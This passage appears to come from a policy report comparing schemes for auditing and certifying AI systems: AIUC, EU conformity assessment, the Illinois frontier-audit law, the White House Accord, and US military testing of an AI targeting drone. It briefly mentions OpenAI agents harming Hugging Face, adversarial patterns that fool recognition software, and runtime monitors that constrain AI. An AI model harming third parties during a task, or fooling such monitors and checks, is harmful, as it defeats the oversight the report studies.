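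Testing every quarter is better than auditing once a year. With the 2% weekly risk assumed earlier for the chatbot, a finding would have a 77% chance of still being true just before the next quarterly test, compared with 35% just before the next annual audit. A pass still applies only to the attacks AIUC tried, and customers would learn more from each quarter's failure rate than from the certificate alone.

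AIUC's independence is harder to assess. For ISO/IEC 42001, international bodies write the standard, national bodies accredit the certifiers, and the certifiers do the audits. AIUC itself is responsible for its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit.

Insurance could give AIUC a reason to test AI agents rigorously, because an insurer that has to pay for an agent's failures loses money if its tests are too easy. But this works only if AIUC bears a large part of the losses on the agents it certifies. AIUC also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from certification and would have few customers if few vendors could meet its standard.

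Early buyers include KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, which has had one of its own agents certified. KPMG names the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey as other certificate holders. It is also joining a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. Most members probably want strict tests because their companies buy AI agents, but a firm that wants to keep its own certificate has a reason to prefer easier ones.

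### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system. Depending on the system, either the developer or a notified body (an outside organisation approved by a member state) checks that it meets legal requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models.

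*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the start date for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Type of system | Who does the assessment | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
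| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires, under AI rules still to come | 2 August 2028 |

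A company that makes hiring software can do its own assessment in the EU, while in New York an employer that uses the same software may need an outside auditor. The European assessment covers much more than the New York audit, and the developer has the training data, which an employer's auditor usually can't see. But the developer wants to sell the product, so it has an interest in a favorable result. EU law relies on regulators to catch a dishonest assessment afterwards, and they may not look until someone complains.

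For physical products, the EU has mostly added AI requirements to existing checks. If medical device law already requires a notified body to assess software that looks for tumours in scans, the same assessment will cover the AI requirements. A manufacturer that may assess its own product by following official standards can continue to do so only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under these product laws can assess AI for now, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

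The 2026 changes also narrowed the category of safety components. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This seems sensible for AI that learns when a lift is busiest, but manufacturers will have to judge some closer cases.

Systems that go on sale before the deadline are exempt from the new requirements unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will therefore be exempt, but if it is intended for public authorities, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives vendors an incentive to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

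Under the European rules, developers whose AI systems need an outside assessment ordinarily choose and pay the assessor, called a notified body. The exception is a small group of cases in which a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. The European Commission will then generally be responsible for the assessment and entrust it to a notified body. The company still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission.

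### Comparing the schemes

| | Local Law 144 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | EU conformity assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Impact ratios by race and sex, with no pass mark | Requirements for how a company manages AI | Accountants' criteria for controls, and AIUC's own standard for agents | Legal requirements for the system and its developer, with some technical standards still missing |
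| Independence | An outside auditor, whom the employer chooses and pays | An outside certifier, which should itself have accreditation | An outside auditor, with tests by AIUC | The developer for most listed uses, and a notified body for some systems |
| Publicity | A summary on the employer's website | A certificate, but usually no audit report | A certificate, with the SOC 2 report usually confidential | A public register of most listed uses, but private technical files |
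| Consequences | Fines for not publishing, but none for a biased result | Loss of the certificate | Loss of the certificate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to fix or withdraw a system |

Of the four, only New York makes companies publish measurements of how a tool treats people, and only the EU can force a company to fix a bad product. Someone who suspects that a hiring tool rejected them unfairly would want both. New York's Local Law 144 might give them a measurement to show a lawyer. The EU's AI Act could let a regulator act but might leave the applicant without test results.

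Under all four, the company has some control over what the assessor examines. New York employers can decide that their software is exempt, and companies that buy certificates choose which parts of the business or which agents to include. Even in the EU, a developer can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. Systems that profile individual people cannot use this exemption, which probably rules it out for most software that scores job applicants. A developer that claims it must document its reasons, show regulators the assessment if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. European regulators will therefore have a list of the registered systems whose developers claim to be exempt, which New York City has never had for its employers.

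## Laws and agreements that call for audits of frontier developers

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028. Other governments have set rules for auditors without requiring audits, accepted promises from companies, or proposed bills that have not passed. These measures differ in whom they cover, who may do the audit, what the auditor assesses and has access to, who reads the result, and what happens after a bad result.

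### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A dangerous model trained with less computing power would not count, so the law could fail to cover some developers that train more efficiently.

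The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment must not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic does. The donations that Transluce receives from Anthropic employees are probably allowed, since they don't come from the company. There is no cooling-off period, and nobody inspects the auditors' work. Only developers can be fined, so a lenient auditor risks little under the Act itself.

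The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds. If the chatbot company promises in its framework to run a chemical weapons test before every release, and the auditor finds an update that went out untested, the auditor must describe this deviation and the reason for it in the report. If the company had promised the test only for "major" releases, it could call the update minor, and the auditor might have nothing to report.

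Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would therefore have to consider whether the developer's public claims about such risks are true, which requires more than reading its procedures. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic probably would not have broken this rule by relying on weak survey evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, because METR agreed with the company's claim.

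The Act lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews or tests of the model, so auditors may have to argue that they need them. It protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The auditor is not among these recipients, so an employee who tells the auditor about an ignored warning may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

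Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions to METR's report as trade secrets. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted report. However, another clause exempts unredacted copies the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

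The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or publishes an inadequate document, so a critical audit report could lead to a penalty even though it is not itself a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, and it is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit might cost. A company that cared only about money would therefore have little reason to buy a thorough audit to avoid a first fine. Bad publicity and the prospect of repeated violations are probably stronger incentives.

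Illinois lawmakers addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by amending their AI accountability bill on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of secrets, according to a local news report, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* that neither California nor New York law requires a comparable audit.

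### A profession that does not exist yet

Bramwell objects that Illinois has required audits from a profession that doesn't exist yet. This is right about standards but perhaps too pessimistic about the number of auditors needed. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. If ten companies fell under the Act and each needed an audit of that size, six people could do all ten in a year. But METR examined a narrow question, and audits five times as large would need about 30 people, close to METR's whole staff.

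Standards are harder to supply. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but, as Cotra points out, the field lacks settled methods. The first Illinois audits will probably come from large firms that are good at checking documents and hire a few specialists for the technical work. Such audits could reveal that a company ignores its own rules, but they are less likely to reveal that those rules rest on bad tests.

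This seems a better reason to expect the first audits to be weak than to delay them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026, giving suppliers almost 18 months to prepare for work they know companies will have to buy.

### California and Virginia

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures concerning auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's name for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California measures and suggested wording for the Illinois bill, so it is not a neutral source on them.

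Neither California measure requires developers to commission audits. The measures could still affect the Illinois audits, because an auditor who examines Anthropic or OpenAI at its San Francisco offices would presumably be conducting an audit in California. A registry also makes it possible to exclude dishonest auditors. But registration alone does not show competence, and an evaluator that avoids the word "audit", as METR once did, might argue that it does not have to register.

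Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors and recommend a law. The Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. It also reports that state lawmakers are using the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a baseline. The framework dates from 2023, and NIST is updating it. States will need to add a lot to it before an auditor could use it to fail a frontier developer.

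### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a way to show that they meet those duties. Signatories agree to test such models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

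The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searches early and in good faith but finds no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help end it.

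The developer includes the evaluators' findings in its report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. The outside reviews are evaluations more than audits, since nobody outside the company has to give an opinion on whether it kept its promises.

European officials can also investigate models themselves. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members or other experts to evaluate it. The Commission can also demand access to the model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

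### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The two-page document calls for four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

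1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The fourth layer is the most promising, because outside findings have often gone unanswered. A committee that hears directly from auditors might also learn of warnings that managers would prefer to ignore. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. But the auditor's report does not go to a regulator or the public under any of the four layers.

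The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding," praised the companies' self-policing, and said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start.

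The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since put pressure on the signatories. It told developers to report incidents when it began work in October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list:

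| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Each company therefore has four weeks to hire an auditor and will do so a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditor may sign the contract before it has any criteria, and the company will write most of them. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract and receive no findings for a year.

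Desai points out a more basic gap, that the Accord never defines an auditor. Her firm, Schellman, sells the accredited services that a stricter definition might favour, but her point is valid regardless. A company could hire a consulting firm that earns far more from other work for that company, or a security contractor that has never tested a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably name evaluators they already work with, since the Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

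The AI Evaluator Forum had published a usable definition in its open letter eleven days earlier. Besides the financial conditions already described, the forum asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The forum and Schellman might disagree about who qualifies, because accreditation tests whether a firm follows recognised procedures, while the forum puts more weight on technical expertise. The companies could have adopted either approach, or both, without any new law.

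The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a second voluntary agreement, adds little. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, and neither the United States nor China signed. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that one had broken the agreement.

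The next table compares the three instruments that say most about outside checks.

| | Illinois | EU code and AI Act | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The six companies that signed |
| Who does the check? | An outsider the developer chooses, with relevant expertise and no financial interest in it | Qualified independent evaluators, and experts the Commission may appoint | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
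| Against what? | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | The developer's risk assessment, under rules in the code | Whether the company's controls work |
| With what access? | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | Enough to evaluate the model, with legal powers for the Commission | Whatever the company and auditor agree |
| Who sees the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | A committee of the company's board |
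| What follows a bad one? | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and orders to restrict or withdraw the model | Pressure from the board and the White House |

### Three bills in Congress

The main congressional proposals rely more on government evaluation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

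Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most direct of the bills, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the president has talked of self-policing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

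The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Its evaluators would be much more like bank supervisors than METR is, because the company could not make them leave. They could still become too deferential, as the New York Fed's examiners did.

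### Mandates or incentives

The most thorough checks so far have been voluntary. OpenAI shared more than 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work and Anthropic gave METR six desks, though no law required either company to do so. A company that has invited an auditor may also answer questions more fully than one whose lawyers limit its answers to what a law requires.

But companies can also decline to take part. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both develop AI models. A mandate also strengthens the auditor's position, but under the Illinois Act a developer can still replace a critical auditor every year, as long as it hires another. The change would show in the next published report, which the lead auditor must sign, but the developer does not have to explain why it changed auditors.

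It is probably better for the law to require an audit but leave wide freedom over methods, because they become outdated quickly. Illinois comes close to this. It could improve its approach with little added burden by requiring developers to announce and explain a change of auditor, as listed American companies already must.

Incentives could encourage deeper audits. For example, a government could require AAL-2 for its contracts, though that would do little about models that only a company's own staff use.

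### State or federal law

A federal law seems to suit companies whose models are used everywhere better than state laws do. Federal agencies also have classified information, while Illinois has given much of the work to its emergency management agency. If several states required separate audits, a developer would pay for overlapping work and have to give more people access to its secrets.

Federal action does not look close. Trump still opposes legislation, and Duball reports that Congress remains at an impasse. Waiting for a single national law would mean no binding audits in the meantime. Duplicate audits are also still a theoretical problem, because only Illinois requires audits.

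A developer can also satisfy the Illinois Act by following federal rules that the state has recognised as equivalent. These must include independent third-party audits and incident reporting at least about as strict as Illinois's own. The Accord would not qualify on the terms reported, since it requires nothing. The MONITOR Act might not qualify either if it relied only on government evaluators, not third parties. A developer could then need both an Illinois audit and federal permission to release a model.

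That overlap may be worth keeping, because a federal evaluator would decide whether one model was safe enough to release, while the Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework all year. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Congress seems more willing than before to let both checks exist.

### Private auditors or government staff

Whether private auditors or government staff are more trustworthy may depend partly on who is in power. A government that sees AI mainly as a race with China might not want its inspectors to delay an American model, and a private auditor would find it easier than those inspectors to publish unfavorable findings.

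An evaluator's legal powers matter more than who employs the evaluator. Government evaluators under a licensing law could stop a release, whereas an Illinois auditor can only describe a deviation and rely on the attorney general to act on the report. An evaluator who can block a product also faces much heavier lobbying, and wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing a release would do more harm than a mistake in an auditor's report.

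Private firms could do the yearly audits, and government evaluators could repeat a random fifth of them, as with the back-checks in Gujarat. The government would need fewer specialists than if it did all the audits. Neither Illinois nor the Accord provides for such repeat audits. The European arrangement comes closest, because the Commission can appoint its own experts after reading the developer's evaluations.

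### Should passing an audit reduce liability?

Companies might accept audits more readily if passing one protected them in court. Anthropic has told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, a developer could reasonably ask what more it should have done.

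Legal protection for developers that pass an audit can weaken their reasons to be careful. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $1 billion in damages. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, so a new safeguard that halves the risk saves it $5 million a year and is worth buying for $4 million a year. Now suppose that passing an audit halves the damages a court can award, though an accident would harm victims just as much. The same safeguard then saves the developer only $2.5 million a year, so a developer that looked only at its costs would not buy it unless the auditor insisted.

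With these invented numbers, the protection is worth $5 million a year to the developer, far more than the $1 million an audit costs. Offering the protection would therefore lead to more audits, and perhaps to fewer safeguards beyond what the auditors check. That trade might be worthwhile if audits were thorough and no law required them. It makes little sense in Illinois, where developers must have the audit anyway and the criteria are largely their own promises.

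The Illinois Act gives no such protection. It leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a developer that passes its audit can still be sued for harm it causes. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A victim might still use a published audit report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, if the redacted version contains enough useful detail.

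The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would suit incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with OpenAI and no chance to inspect its agents. It would also give developers a reason to seek audits that find problems early, because passing one would not protect them from liability.

A court could sensibly treat a thorough audit as some evidence that a developer took care, while looking at what the auditor examined and whether the developer acted on the findings. An AAL-1 audit of a chatbot should count for very little if the harm came from an unreleased agent that the auditor never saw. Under this approach, people who were harmed would keep their right to compensation even if the auditor had missed something.

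## How armed forces test and approve AI systems

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces use their own rules to decide when a weapon is ready, and the American rules are public in enough detail to follow one system through them.

Suppose the US Army buys software for a small armed drone. The software finds vehicles in the drone's video and labels each one by type, such as tank, truck or ambulance. A soldier watches the screen, picks a target and orders an attack, and the drone then steers itself to that vehicle. The table shows the usual steps in testing and approving such a system, although their order varies and some overlap.

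| Step | Who acts | Evidence | What can stop the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data and model tests | The contractor, with government engineers | Error rates for each type of vehicle | Too many errors, or too little data to tell |
| Integration | The contractor and the Army's programme office | Results with the real camera, processor and radio | Delays or faults when the parts work together |
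| Developmental testing | The contractor and government testers | Whether the drone meets its specification, and how it fails | A missed requirement or a safety fault |
| Operational testing | Government testers, with ordinary soldiers | Whether crews can do their job with it in realistic conditions | A finding that it is ineffective or unsuitable |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | A written opinion on whether its use would be lawful | A finding that it would be unlawful |
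| Approval | Acquisition officials, plus three senior officials for many autonomous weapons | A decision to put it into use | A refusal |
| Monitoring | The Army and the Pentagon's testing offices | Data from the field and tests of updates | New limits on use, or withdrawal |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that contractors and the government share developmental testing, while only the government does operational testing. Testers report what they find, but other officials decide whether the project continues.

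### Data, model and integration tests

The contractor first tests the recognition software alone, on images that were not used to train it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. Testers might have thousands of photographs of an enemy's tanks on parade but hardly any of the same tanks under camouflage nets in the snow.

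The mix of test images also affects the results. Suppose the software recognises 95% of enemy tanks and wrongly labels 2% of other vehicles as tanks. If half the vehicles in the test images are tanks, 98% of its tank alerts will be right. Now suppose the drone searches a district with 20 tanks and 980 other vehicles. The software will find 19 of the tanks and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly half its alerts will be wrong. Its error rates are the same as before, but a commander who had seen only the 98% figure would trust its alerts far too much.

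Engineers then install the software on the drone, where it may have to run on a much smaller processor than the laboratory's and analyse video degraded by vibration and a weak radio link. If it takes half a second to analyse a frame while the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the drone has moved 12.5 metres by the time the label appears.

Some faults go unnoticed because each team checks only its own part. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group sees that a pattern placed in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

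Their remedy is an assurance case that covers performance, safety, security and law together. Its top claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. In three phases, a team prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it.

Five of the paper's seven authors work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but the framework is a nonbinding proposal. Under the framework, a system is "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. For a weapon, many of those stakeholders will work for the department that wants to use it.

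### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing shows whether a drone meets its specification, which helps only if the specification is clear. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, incomplete, subjective or impossible to test. An example would be "recognise enemy vehicles reliably". A testable version would be "label at least 95% of tanks correctly from two kilometres in daylight, and mislabel no more than 2% of civilian trucks".

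The guidebook is advice, so a programme may depart from it. It also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. The Army could argue that software that only labels vehicles on a screen is such an aid, but the guidebook seems to apply to a drone that steers itself to a target.

The guidebook's methods include a mixture of live, virtual and constructive testing. In a live test, real crews fly real drones. In a virtual test, real crews use simulators, and in a constructive test the computer simulates the crews as well. Simulation is cheap enough to cover thousands of situations, but testers need real flights to check that simulated snow and smoke affect the software as real snow and smoke do. The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers play the enemy and try to make the system fail.

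In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the drone try it out. They may be tired, rushed and have little training, and the testers may jam their radios. These tests are the best chance to find out whether crews trust the software too much or too little.

In the district with 20 tanks, a careful crew might reject 18 of the 20 false alarms, leaving two wrong vehicles as possible targets. A crew that has come to trust the software after weeks of good results might reject only ten. A crew that has seen the software make a few embarrassing mistakes could ignore its labels and miss real tanks. A test of the software alone would give the same score in all three cases. Testers can measure both problems by mixing wrong labels with correct ones and counting which the crew accepts.

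### What 29 field trials can show

By the formula given earlier for tests without failures, 29 successful trials support the claim that a system is at least 90% reliable, with 95% confidence. A drone that succeeded only 90% of the time would get through all 29 with a probability of

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

With 28 trials the figure is 5.2%, just over the limit. If one trial fails, the testers need 46 in total to support the same claim.

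A 90% standard is modest, since it allows the drone to fail on one mission in ten. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes 299 trials without a failure. As with the chatbot, a good system will often fail a test that allows no failures. A drone with 95% reliability has only a 23% chance of getting through all 29 trials.

The result also applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. If all 29 flights were over a dry desert range by day, they would provide almost no evidence about how the system performs over a forest at night. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and vehicles with and without camouflage make 36 combinations. Running 29 trials in each would take 1,044 flights, without covering smoke, damaged vehicles or different camera angles.

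Testers can reduce this number with simulation and with statistical designs that vary several conditions at once. But both methods rely on assumptions about how the software behaves between the conditions tested. These assumptions are riskier for recognition software than for an engine, because a small change in the image can make the software fail abruptly. Where evidence is limited, the safest course is to approve the drone only for the conditions that testers have covered.

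An enemy who adapts is harder to allow for than bad weather, because the enemy will try to fool the software. If an opposing army finds a paint pattern that makes its tanks look like trucks, it can paint every tank that way. The software's chance of missing a tank could then rise from 5% to near certainty for all of them at once, even though the original trials were sound.

### Weapons reviews

Lawyers as well as engineers examine the drone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops or buys the weapon. The article does not specify who must do the review or require the state to publish it.

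The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a legal review before the department buys or modifies one, under a separate law-of-war directive of July 2020. That directive appears to be still in force, since the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memo of 9 June on another subject, cites the 2020 version. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

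A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume it will fire where the soldier points it. A lawyer reviewing a drone that identifies targets with AI needs the test results, because how reliably the drone can tell soldiers from civilians depends partly on how often its software is wrong. The review might find the drone lawful against armoured vehicles in open country but not in a town where ambulances and buses share the road with tanks.

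A favourable review also does not make every attack lawful. The commander still has to judge each one, including the likely harm to civilians.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires much more senior officials to approve some weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version dates from 2023.

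It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The Army's drone is semi-autonomous because a soldier picks the vehicle. The drone needs rigorous testing and a legal review but not the senior review described below.

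Now suppose the contractor adds a mode in which the drone searches an area and attacks any tank it finds. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even if crews can still use the old mode. It then normally needs approval twice.

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it limits attacks to the time and area the commander intended, and that there are adequate plans for testing. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.
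2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The final legal review, operator training and monitoring must also be in place.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for the chance and consequences of failure to be as low as possible, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. That flexibility makes sense for rules that cover systems as different as missile defences and small drones, but two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

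Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review, mainly operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the rules on testing and legal review still apply.

Under the directive, the department's purchasing guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. New York has no similar requirement for employers that decide their hiring software is exempt, though the directive does not require the department to publish its reasons.

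### Where the definitions get difficult

Software can move a weapon between the categories without any change to its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its makers and users have required an operator to approve each attack. A reviewer therefore has to know which modes the crew can switch on and who is allowed to do so.

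The commentary also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, such a formation is a specific group that an operator can select. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the recognition software makes a decision that the commander thought a person had already made.

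The directive does not cover unarmed drones. If the Army put the same software on an unarmed scout drone that sent tank locations to an artillery battery, a false label could kill just as many people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right for software whose suggestions crews have little time to check. But applying this rule to every map and database that helps someone choose a target would overwhelm the reviewers.

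### Updates and monitoring after approval

If an enemy paints its tanks in a new pattern, the Army might have to retrain the software within days. The new version may recognise the repainted tanks but do worse on other objects, such as civilian tractors. The directive therefore requires further testing after changes, to check that important safety features still work, and calls for automated tests whenever feasible.

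Repeating all 1,044 flights after every monthly update would take 12,528 flights a year. Instead, the testers could run each new version on a large library of recorded video, compare its results with the previous version's, and fly a few missions in the conditions where the results changed most. They should keep part of the library secret from the contractor.

A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those in the original approval. The directive does not define how large a change must be, so a series of small updates could avoid review, as with the live certification described earlier. A simple safeguard would be to compare each new version with the approved version as well as the previous one.

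If the Army moves the drone from a desert to a city, the old evidence no longer covers its use, even if the code is identical. The directive calls for monitoring changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and how crews use the weapon. Kapusta and colleagues likewise want any declaration of assurance to depend on continued checks.

The contractor cannot update the drone's software at will. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep the tested version in use, but slow approval could leave soldiers with software that the enemy has already learned to fool.

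### Runtime assurance

Testing may not find every mistake an AI system can make, so engineers also use runtime assurance to limit the damage from mistakes during a mission. On a drone controlled by AI, a small program called a monitor checks whether the drone is about to leave limits that engineers have set. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup, which might turn the drone round or end the attack. Because the monitor and the backup follow a few fixed rules, engineers can verify them much more thoroughly than the AI.

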